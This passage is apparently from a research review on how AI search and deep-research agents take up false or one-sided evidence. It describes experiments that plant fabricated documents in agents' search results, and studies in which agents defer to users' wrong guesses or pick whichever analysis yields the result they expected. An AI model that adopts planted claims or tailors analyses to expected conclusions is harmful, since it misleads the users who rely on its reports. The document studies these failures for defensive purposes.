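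Evidence from real chatbots fits this explanation. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study of chatbot answers about Kremlin claims, also attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites more to gaps in credible information than to deliberate manipulation. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

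Familiar topics help too, because the model can compare a page with what it already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents often use the web to confirm an answer they already have, and that they scored 25 to 40 points lower on questions about facts from the previous 90 days than on an older test. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that three small, older models could distinguish real news from false claims that fact-checkers had already checked, but two of them did much worse on newly generated falsehoods. The two sets of claims also differed in format, so novelty may not be the only reason.

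Invented topics are the extreme case because there are no competing pages and no correction. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted material on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited a made-up concept within a week, while most of the other topics had little effect. Bixonimania spread under the same conditions as the made-up concept. Shopping is a milder case. In a company's test reported by Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity showed risky shops in 8%, 4% and 15% of answers, most often for smaller brands. The dementia question probably falls in between. A model's training covers a common blood-pressure drug in depth, but if a new page misreports last month's trial, there may be no correction yet.

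Newer models resist some bad pages much better. Dong and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were generally safer than those that answer directly. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) covered 6,156 shopping trips by nine models. Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal, although the average rate was 37%. A plausible document with no visible flaw is harder to resist, as GPT-5.4's results in *DRNOISE* show. The newest models in the controlled experiments are from the GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generation. The more capable models released since then will probably reason better about conflicting evidence, but GPT-5.4 could already do that in 91 cases out of 100 when it had all the records. Models would improve more if they kept searching after finding a plausible answer.

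## How a false finding survives into a long research report

A deep research system runs more searches and reads more sources than a short-answer agent, so it has more chances to catch a false page. It also has more chances to lose track of where a claim came from, because it writes from notes that it may have condensed several times. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a false conclusion from a search result ends up in the finished report.

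### The MisKnow-Agent experiment

The researchers used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard set of requests for long reports. For each task, a program called MisKnow-Agent generated a false conclusion and documents to support it. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The false conclusion is that a new keyword in Gaussian 23, a made-up chemistry program supposedly released in 2024, solves the problem and improves accuracy by at least 17.3%. The documents also cite an invented 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis* that found the method the most reliable available, and falsely claim that 92% of research groups in the field already use it.

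Each document had one of four styles (academic paper, news article, blog or social media post) and came from one of 15 made-up institutions, five each with high, medium and low authority. That gives 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the quality checks. Five language models with web search judged every document. If any accepted a document as real, the program rewrote it, and the researchers kept only documents that all five rejected. They also compared the 100 false conclusions with primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed papers, and confirmed that all were false.

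The researchers then added the documents to the search results of two open-source deep research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without publishing anything on the real web. They ran each system with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, but they couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on.

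The main measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate, the share of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion as their own. A report that only quoted the conclusion, called it uncertain or rejected it did not count as adopting it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports. Because it had also written the documents and powered two of the six combinations of system and model, its scoring needed an independent check. Two people scored a random sample of 300 reports without seeing its scores, and it agreed with their final labels 99.7% of the time.

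### How many documents it takes

Without a misleading document, none of the six combinations adopted a false conclusion. This was expected, since a model is very unlikely to invent the same keyword by itself. The result ties the later adoptions to the documents, but it doesn't show that the reports were otherwise accurate.

With one misleading document, the adoption rate averaged 54.7%. It was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Adding documents made little difference, perhaps because one was already enough in cases where the model would accept the claim at all.

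Gemini responded more to repetition. Its rate was 27% with one document and 54% with three, and then stayed between 50% and 56%. This fits a bias that *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found in six deep research systems, including Gemini's and OpenAI's. The researchers grouped the passages each system retrieved by similarity of content. Among highly relevant groups, the systems ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, so a point that many pages repeated was more likely to get into the report.

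The position of the misleading documents in the search results made almost no difference to the adoption rate. The rate was 66.2% when the researchers put them at the top of the ten results, 64.5% when they put them at the bottom and 65.5% when they left them where their relevance placed them. The program had written each misleading document's search snippet to state or imply the false conclusion, so a model could pick it up from anywhere in the list without opening the page.

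This doesn't contradict *The Synthetic Web*, which always placed the false article at the top and so measured the effect of adding it rather than the effect of its rank. Ranking still matters because it determines which ten pages the system receives.

### When the document arrives

Timing made a much larger difference. In a separate test, the researchers added up to three documents to the first search, to later searches, or to the end of the last list of results before the system wrote its report.

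| When the documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

When a false claim turns up early, the system can weigh it against everything it finds afterwards. In the dementia example, if the made-up trial turns up in the first search, three real trials from the next few searches might outweigh it. If it turns up in the last search, the system starts writing without another search in which to look for the trial's registration.

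Part of the jump comes from the test's design. In the middle condition, documents appeared only when they matched a query, so some runs may never have retrieved one, whereas the researchers always added them to the last list. Comparing the first search with the last is fairer because the researchers added documents directly to both lists. The difference between those two is 45 percentage points.

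Other evidence suggests that agents favour what they find early. Zhan and colleagues traced which retrieved passages supported a system's statements, and found that the systems used far fewer passages from late in the research, even when the later results were more relevant. On that evidence, a late document should do little harm. These documents may have been an exception because they offered a complete answer to the user's question, which an agent could pick out even while skimming, whereas most late results add detail to what the agent already has. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) includes both patterns in one type of error, in which an agent relies on early or prominent sources instead of checking conflicting ones against each other.

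### Papers, posts and prestigious institutions

Documents written as academic papers were the most persuasive, with an adoption rate of 61.0%. Blogs followed at 53.0%, news articles at 44.0% and social media posts at 37.5%. Papers had the highest rate and social media posts the lowest in all six combinations.

The institution's prestige had a smaller effect. The rate was 61.0% for high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low, so most of the difference is between medium and low. *DRNOISE* similarly found that an anonymous forum post was less persuasive than a trade review, but that an official audit was no more persuasive than the review. Models seem to find obscure sources somewhat less persuasive than ordinary ones, but famous sources only slightly more so.

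The effects of style and prestige are hard to compare directly, because the styles also differed in length and content. The instructions for a paper specified 1,200 to 2,000 words with methods, numerical results and references, while a post had 120 to 300 words and no citations. Papers may have done better partly because they contained more apparent evidence. To vary prestige, the program changed only the publisher, web address and kind of outlet, and kept the quality of the writing the same.

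Gemini showed the same order but was much more sensitive to prestige, adopting 54% of the false conclusions from high-authority institutions and only 8% of those from low-authority ones. This caution would help more against personal blogs and unknown forums than against a weak or fabricated study on a well-known preprint server.

### How notes lose their sources and doubts

An agent's notes can lose information each time a model shortens or rewrites them.

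The first summary of a study often leaves out the study's limits. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people, though newer models may overgeneralise less. In the dementia example, this kind of summary would turn "patients over 70 at one clinic who took the drug developed dementia less often" into "the drug lowers the risk of dementia".

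A claim can also lose its signs of uncertainty when software stores it for later use. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that extract facts from conversations and save them for an AI agent. Given a passing remark that Alice had become an administrator, both products stored it as established fact in every test, while a simpler tool that saved the original words never did.

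Kwon then gave five models different wordings of the same false claim and asked them to approve or refuse Alice's requests for access. When the claim was a flat statement, the models wrongly approved 81% of the requests. Attributing the statement to a user made little or no difference for four of the five. "Reportedly", which is common in research notes, also had little effect on most of them. Adding "probably" cut the rate to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. The models were therefore responding mainly to how confident the wording was, and much less to where the claim came from. The tasks were simple office decisions, so the percentages don't carry over to research reports, but a report writer working from notes also has to judge a claim by its wording.

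*FACTWASH* (2026) separates two kinds of damage to a note. If the note loses its source, nobody can check the claim later, and if it loses its hedge, a tentative claim looks settled. In the dementia example, an agent can't easily find out that the journal has retracted the study if the note omits the journal's name. If the note omits the words "small observational study", the agent has no reason to look. An ordinary test of factual accuracy would miss both omissions because the claim itself hasn't changed.

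Keeping the doubt in a separate, labelled field helps somewhat. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), models compressed notes on 60 claims, with the source and degree of certainty either in brackets after the claim or in separate fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 30.3% of the time with fields and 14.4% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 56.1% and 40.8% of the time. The compression was extreme, with eight notes reduced to 25 words or fewer, and in many of the cases where the doubt was lost, the model had dropped the whole claim. With Sonnet, the fields gave almost no advantage when sources disagreed, which is when a research agent most needs a record of who claimed what, although only seven of the claims were of this kind.

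Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, and information can be lost at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They checked sentences from three open-source systems against the material that the agent writing each sentence had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, only 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had lost important context, but 70.8% of the sentences in notes that combined several documents contained a mistake. About four-fifths of these mistakes were statements that the agent's material did not fully support, and the rest were problems with citations.

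Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's final writer the original extracts instead of the combined notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, a modest gain given standard errors of about four points. This kind of test measures only whether a system reports its sources faithfully, so a claim copied accurately from a false document would count as correct. Better citations therefore wouldn't have stopped the reports in the MisKnow-Agent experiment from adopting false conclusions, though they would have made it easier for readers to find the document responsible.

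*MuninAI* (2026) points out that a model that drafts a report one section at a time may never have two contradictory papers in its context at once. The *MuninAI* system groups its notes by sub-question and automatically compares the values in them to flag conflicts before writing. It also records whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet.

It is less clear how often a report's errors come from earlier errors in the notes. In the five systems whose plans they could see, Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of all steps were planned on the basis of something the system had made up earlier, so these errors seldom sent the research in a wrong direction. The count leaves out false claims that a system copied accurately from a web page, the kind that Zhu and colleagues studied.

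### How DeerFlow and WebThinker carry evidence forward

The two open-source systems in the main experiment handle evidence differently. According to the documentation for ByteDance's *DeerFlow*, a planner divides the task into steps (at most three by default), a researcher searches the web, and a reporter writes up the findings. Zhu and colleagues found that DeerFlow's search queries stay close to the user's question, and that the researcher keeps the retrieved documents in its observations and passes them to the reporter. A misleading document can therefore reach the reporter largely intact.

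*WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks the task into narrower questions and writes while it searches. The main model sends a second process to explore the web and gets back a short answer, while the pages go into a store called the document memory. When the main model decides to draft or edit a section, it sends an instruction to an assistant model, which receives the current draft and only the best-matching documents from the memory. The main model does not automatically receive the draft.

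WebThinker adopted false conclusions less often, in 55.0% of reports on average compared with 67.0% for DeerFlow. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues split the adoption rate into two parts:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the system retrieved a misleading document × share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion

| Model and system | Retrieved a misleading document | Adopted the conclusion after retrieving one | Adoption rate |
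|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker did better mostly because it found the documents less often. Its narrower questions may have matched them less well, through luck more than judgement. With Qwen3.5-397B, both systems nearly always found a document, but WebThinker was less likely to accept the conclusion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that condensing and redrafting may sometimes remove a false claim. Condensing can therefore help as well as harm, since it may remove the claim itself instead of the doubts about it. The evidence for this benefit is weak, because the difference between the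 systems was statistically significant only for Intern-S1-Pro.

The document memory can also reintroduce a false claim. In the WebThinker runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro that the researchers inspected, the system retrieved misleading evidence early and reused it when writing the report. Choosing documents by relevance naturally leads to this, because a document written to answer the user's exact question will match the section that answers it.

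A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to false findings. Of the three models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest on a broad index of model performance, followed by Qwen3.5-397B and then Intern-S1-Pro, but Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest adoption rate in both systems. Three models are too few to rule out a general trend, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models.

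### Why models adopt claims they can recognise as false

All three models that ran the research systems were among the five that had vetted the documents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, rejected all of these documents during vetting but later endorsed the false conclusion in at least 60% of its reports.

The researchers kept only documents that all five models rejected during vetting, so their unanimous rejection can't be used to estimate how well the models detect false documents in general. It does show that each model could reject these particular documents when asked.

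Vetting was also much easier than research. The instructions told the model to search for the document's specific numbers, check whether the institution published such work, distrust the web address, and label the document misleading if it found no support for the central claim. A model could follow that rule correctly without identifying what was wrong with the claim, and it might also reject a genuine but obscure study. A research agent normally has no such instructions. It has to answer a question, and the misleading document contains an answer with figures and references.

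Experiments on simpler tasks support the idea that explicitly asking a model for a judgement changes what it does. In *Beyond Belief*, five models received 196 false notices that called for actions such as making a payment, giving out login details or changing a schedule. In the standard setup, the model rated the notice's credibility before the user asked it to act. Without this rating, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest performer, it rose from 29% to 48%.

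Even after giving a notice a low credibility rating, the models still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. These tasks put more pressure on a model than research does, because the user had directly asked for the action. But a research agent could also fail to ask whether a source is credible, or doubt the source and use it anyway. Zhu and colleagues tried two defences, a prompt asking for verification and a check of the finished report, which lowered the adoption rate but not to zero.

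### What the rates mean for ordinary searches

The 54.7% average is the adoption rate when a misleading document is among the sources a system can find. The share of ordinary reports with a false conclusion also depends on how often users' questions lead to such documents, which nobody has measured well. If one question in a hundred led to one, and systems adopted its conclusion at the same rate, about one report in 180 would be wrong for this reason. Dong and colleagues' count of content farms among top results doesn't measure how often this happens, because a low-quality page may be correct or irrelevant to the conclusion.

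MisKnow-Agent also tailored each false document to a particular task and gave it a snippet that stated the conclusion, whereas a false page on the real web usually answers a slightly different question. This probably makes the experimental rates higher than the rates for ordinary errors.

The effect of using invented claims is harder to predict. As in *The Synthetic Web*, no page rebutted them, which probably raised the adoption rates. But an invented claim is also easy to expose, because a search for Gaussian 23 would turn up no such program. A real but badly designed study is harder to catch. Its journal, authors and numbers all exist, so it would probably pass the checks that the five vetting models used.

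Gemini's results are the least informative about the open web because it received the documents as user-supplied files. A user who supplies a file may seem to be vouching for it, so a system could reasonably give it more weight than a page it had found itself. Gemini did not accept the files uncritically, since its adoption rate for low-authority institutions was 8%. To learn how Gemini would treat the same documents as search results, Google or someone else who controls its search tool would have to repeat the test.

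## How one-sided evidence skews hypotheses and data analysis

A research agent can reach a false conclusion even when every document it reads is accurate. Suppose ten teams test whether a blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia. The drug has no effect, but one team finds a benefit by chance, and only that team publishes. An agent that searches for evidence will find one accurate paper and nothing against it. Checking the paper's authors, journal and numbers won't help, because the contrary evidence is in the nine unpublished studies.

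Publication bias means that positive results, which support the hypothesis being tested, are published more often than null results, which find no clear effect. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research, cites a study of social science experiments in which teams with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to publish than teams with null results. Search can add to the bias by missing negative findings that papers do report, because authors often leave them out of titles, abstracts and keywords.

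What the agent has read then influences which hypotheses it tests, how it analyses the data and how large an effect it expects.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time (a power of 0.8) and find an effect 5% of the time when there is none. That gives 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones. The other 875 studies find nothing, including 20 that miss a true effect. Journals publish all 125 positive results but only one in ten null results, or 87.5 on average.

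positive share of published results = 125 / (125 + 87.5) ≈ 59%

true share of published hypotheses = (80 + 2) / (125 + 87.5) ≈ 39%

Now let the search tool favour positive papers by 1.4 to 1, so that each one counts 1.4 times:

positive share of retrieved results = (1.4 × 125) / (1.4 × 125 + 87.5) ≈ 67%

true share of retrieved hypotheses = (1.4 × 80 + 2) / (1.4 × 125 + 87.5) ≈ 43%

| | Results that are positive | Hypotheses that are true |
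|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 studies | 12.5% | 10% |
| Published studies | 59% | 39% |
| Studies the agent retrieves | 67% | 43% |

An agent that took the retrieved papers at face value would think two-thirds of the hypotheses were true, when fewer than half are.

The share of true hypotheses also rises at each step, because a hypothesis with a positive result is more likely to be true than one with a null result. An agent looking for promising ideas would therefore do better choosing from the published papers than choosing at random from all 1,000 hypotheses. The filter also doesn't make any single positive result less reliable, since the chance that it is right stays at 64% (80 out of 125) throughout.

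Selective publication misleads the agent more when many teams test the same hypothesis and the agent weighs their results against each other. If 20 teams test a false hypothesis, on average one gets a positive result and 19 get null results. If one in ten null results is published, the agent finds about two null papers for each positive one instead of 19, so the evidence against the hypothesis looks weaker than it is.

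### The null-result gap

Chauhan calls the difference between apparent and real success the null-result gap, Δ. For a published hypothesis h, it is:

Δ = P(the literature presents h as successful) − P(h is true or replicates)

In the worked example, the gap is 20 percentage points among published studies and 23 among the retrieved ones. Chauhan's estimate for psychology is much larger, at 56 points. It assumes that 92% of published hypotheses look successful and subtracts the 36% of studies that held up when other researchers repeated them. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points. Chauhan presents all three estimates as rough and chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, so the fields may not be typical of science. Also, a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

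The paper then argues that an AI research system widens the gap in three stages, as it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates the resulting ideas. It gives each stage a multiplier and defines an amplification index as their product:

A = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan assumed these multipliers, guided by effects from related research, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The writing multiplier of 1.3, for example, is a cautious allowance for the overgeneralised summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found. The retrieval multiplier of 1.4 is based partly on the 40-point difference in publication, which the gap already includes.

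The paper also defines the index in two ways, first as the product of the multipliers and then as that product times the gap. The product, 2.18, describes how much the system amplifies the gap. Multiplying it by psychology's gap of 0.56 gives about 1.22, which would be the size of the amplified gap, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Chauhan acknowledges that 1.22 is not a probability and interprets it as a sign that the system has little pressure left to represent failures.

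Multiplying probably overstates the effect. In the worked example, a search preference of 1.4 widened the gap by only about 15%, because the search brought in more true positives as well as more false ones. The paper argues reasonably that the stages push in the same direction, but its index is not a usable estimate of the size of their combined effect.

Chauhan uses ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for later, as an example of a hypothesis that could mislead an agent. An agent asked for ways to improve self-control could find many supportive papers and propose a treatment based on them. If it missed the large 2016 replication that found little support, it would revive a failed idea without fabricating anything. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether models are too optimistic. Researchers would give models the starting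 details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for each trial's chance of success and compare the answers with the actual outcomes. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but it has no results yet.

### From reading to variables and prior assumptions

*Knowledge-Informed Automatic Feature Extraction via Collaborative Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes Rogue One, a group of agents that creates new variables from a dataset and can search the web for ideas. When given data on heart disease, it looked up the disease's link with cholesterol. It also often looked up guidelines for deciding whether to keep a variable. The web can therefore influence both which variables such a system tries and how it decides which to keep. If null results are missing from the web, the system will tend to try variables that someone once found to matter.

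Outside sources can also prevent mistakes and improve results, so removing them would have drawbacks. *DataSage* (2025) describes a data agent without outside information that misread a drop in commercial activity coinciding with the Chinese Spring Festival. In *SASAV* (2026), an agent that produces scientific images covered the important regions of a combustion simulation better with web search than without it. *BioVerge* (2025) found that an agent proposing biomedical hypotheses did best with a combination of information sources, although the test measured the novelty and quality of the proposals, not whether they were true.

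Prior assumptions have the most direct effect on a result. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of effects that the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and combines it with the data. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average in which each weight w is one divided by the squared standard error:

combined estimate = (w_prior × prior + w_data × data) / (w_prior + w_data)

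Suppose the patient records show no effect of the drug, with a relative risk of dementia of 1.00 and a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.22. The agent has read only favourable papers, so it expects a relative risk of 0.70 and gives that prior the same weight as the data. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios, gives a relative risk of 0.84 with an interval from 0.73 to 0.96. The agent therefore reports a clear protective effect that the records don't show.

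Language models tend to make their priors too narrow, which gives those priors too much weight in the analysis. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) cites a study of eleven models whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) also found many overconfident priors for heart disease. The prompt asked the models to simulate a literature review, and the researchers wondered whether this led the models to recall strong textbook associations without the nuance. A real search might do better if it returned small and conflicting studies, but a one-sided search could make the model even more confident.

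### Searching for confirmation

The way an agent searches can also leave it with one-sided evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared, and found that more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses. That share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models in this test used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

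The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer. Without search tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they could search the remaining documents, the average fell to 6.2%. The agents seem to depend on finding support for a guess and to abandon even a correct one when they find none. Distraction may explain part of the drop, because some of the remaining documents were easy to mistake for relevant ones.

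An agent can reasonably start from a guess, as human researchers do, but this becomes a fault if the guess determines which evidence the agent sees. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this in small invented worlds with documents on both sides of a question. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

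The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 42. Both models found the opposing documents much less often than without it. Qwen3-Next lost 34 points, mainly because it did not open the opposing documents. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15 to 22 points, though they usually opened those documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

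These results don't prove that the models favored confirming evidence. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returned pages about that name. The models may also have been deferring to the user. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own first guess.

Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23 points for Qwen3-Next. It lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened opposing documents more often.

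Time already spent on a wrong idea can also make an agent slower to drop it. Xiao and Yu gave agents either a history of ten fruitless search steps or a neutral history of the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after the fruitless history. Qwen3-Next had the largest drop, changing strategy in 87% of runs with the neutral history and 23.5% with the fruitless one.

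### Different conclusions from the same data

An agent's expectations can also affect how it analyses data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence in a set of gene-related tasks so that the data contradicted what a model might already know. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when the tasks used meaningless labels instead of gene names. The agents could read the data, but they often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

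In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents 20,000 synthetic patient records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data contained a real harmful effect and stayed the same each time, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X. Beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely. Three of them consistently found harm when the exposure was labelled alcohol, but not when it was labelled vaccination.

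Part of the difference came from whether the agent adjusted for clinic visits and medication that came after the exposure. These can be consequences of the exposure, so adjusting for them removes some of its effect from the estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with this adjustment in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs.

The agents might have had a medical reason to treat the two exposures differently, so Yang built a second dataset with no true effect, in which the same adjustment made the exposure look harmful. In the first dataset, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 had used the adjustment more often for vaccination than for alcohol. In the second, they used it in 12% and 20% of alcohol runs, respectively, and never for vaccination. A fixed view about clinic visits can't easily explain this reversal, which suggests that the agents favoured whichever analysis gave the result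 they expected.

Background knowledge often improves an analysis, and surprising claims reasonably require stronger evidence. But a user who asks what a dataset shows may get an answer that depends on beliefs the agent never mentioned. Clearer instructions reduced the gap between GLM-5.2's alcohol and vaccination conclusions from 88 points to 54. These instructions specified the effect to estimate and marked which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the misleading adjustment, but it lost 42 points in Xiao and Yu's search test, so consistency in data analysis evidently doesn't guarantee balanced searching.

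### The forking-paths experiment

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned beliefs to agents to see how far their conclusions would diverge. The title refers to the many reasonable choices an analyst faces, which can lead to different results from the same data. The study used four questions, which concerned immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. The researchers told every agent to be rigorous and did not tell any of them to seek a particular result.

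Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. It could see its earlier results, and at the end it chose one of the 100 models to report.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, their estimated effects differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to break any real link with welfare attitudes.

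The two groups started with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds. One agent with an anti-immigration belief took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with the opposite belief saw a similar estimate, attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report.

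An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%) by majority vote, although they often disagreed with one another. Both the AI and human reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 models, so they could not tell whether the agent had picked a convenient model.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value as a check on such choices. It measures how unusual a reported result t is among the other sound analyses that someone could have run on the same data:

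m = 2 × min( share of analyses with results ≤ t, share with results ≥ t )

For the immigration question, researchers compared 897 results from human teams with 4,392 analyses by agents. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked their analyses at random from the agents' set. The method costs about $100 per question. Its results depend on which analyses the agents try, so a biased result could look typical if the agents had all read the same one-sided papers.

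The experiment varied the belief assigned to each agent, not the documents it retrieved. The agents worked with files, a command line and Python. The results show how a belief can affect an analysis, but they do not show whether reading one-sided papers would give an agent such a belief.

### Evidence that beliefs matter less

Two other experiments found weaker effects of belief alone. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed their methods but hardly changed their average estimates. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

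An explicit instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis had a far larger effect. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, although its estimates stayed much the same. In many of those runs, it had not set a rule in advance for what would count as support. The number of Codex runs that supported the hypothesis rose only from 3 to 5.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 5,000 runs on three other datasets. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But agents encouraged to look for supportive results backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

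The studies' different designs may explain much of their disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs and looked at the one result each agent chose after ten rounds. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a single belief with a neutral prompt and averaged all the models in each run, which would hide a biased final choice.

Results that seem to conflict may also differ only in precision. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a US health survey and another to find none. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10-unit increase in vitamin D. The second reported no association, but its 95% interval on the same scale ran from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule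 out the link, but a reader who saw only its conclusion would assume there was no link.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a data-analysis agent's sources while keeping the model, question and dataset the same. *DRNOISE* changed only the documents available to an agent, but its tasks involved looking up records rather than analyzing data. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents search the web freely in every condition, so they could not measure how search affected the results. The Rogue One paper warns that web search can bring in noisy and biased information, and suggests a curated vector database for fields such as medicine, but that is a recommendation rather than a finding.

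The case that one-sided sources skew data analysis therefore combines separate findings. Documents can change what agents conclude in written reports, as false documents did in the MisKnow-Agent experiment, and beliefs can change how agents analyse data. A one-sided set of true papers could plausibly change an agent's beliefs and, in turn, its data analysis, but nobody has measured the size of this combined effect. An agent might hold a belief from its prompt more firmly than one it picked up from reading, or it might find papers full of numbers more persuasive than a sentence in a prompt.

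To test directly whether one-sided evidence skews analysis, researchers could give agents patient records with a known true effect and randomly assign each agent to a full set of studies, only the positive studies, or no search. They could ask each agent what effect it expected before and after reading, then compare the groups' choices of variables, statistical models and final estimates. They would need many runs, since agents often reach different results under identical conditions. The full set would also have to include unpublished null results, because a curated database built from published papers can have the same publication bias as the web.

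## Checking evidence during open web search

The least restrictive remedy is to let the agent search the whole web but require it to check what it finds. The agent can still find a trial published last week, and nobody has to decide in advance which sites are reliable. But the agent has to keep searching after it finds a plausible answer, which most of the agents in the earlier experiments failed to do.

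### The checking procedure

Suppose the agent finds a news article reporting that the blood-pressure drug cut the risk of dementia by 30% in a trial. It should start by tracing the claim to its primary source, here the trial's published paper and its entry in a public registry. The trial may have found the benefit only in patients under 75, or measured memory scores instead of dementia. If the agent finds no paper or registry entry, it should leave the claim out or call it unconfirmed. Tracing also exposes some fabrications. Anyone who traced bixonimania to its source, a preprint, could have read there that the work was made up.

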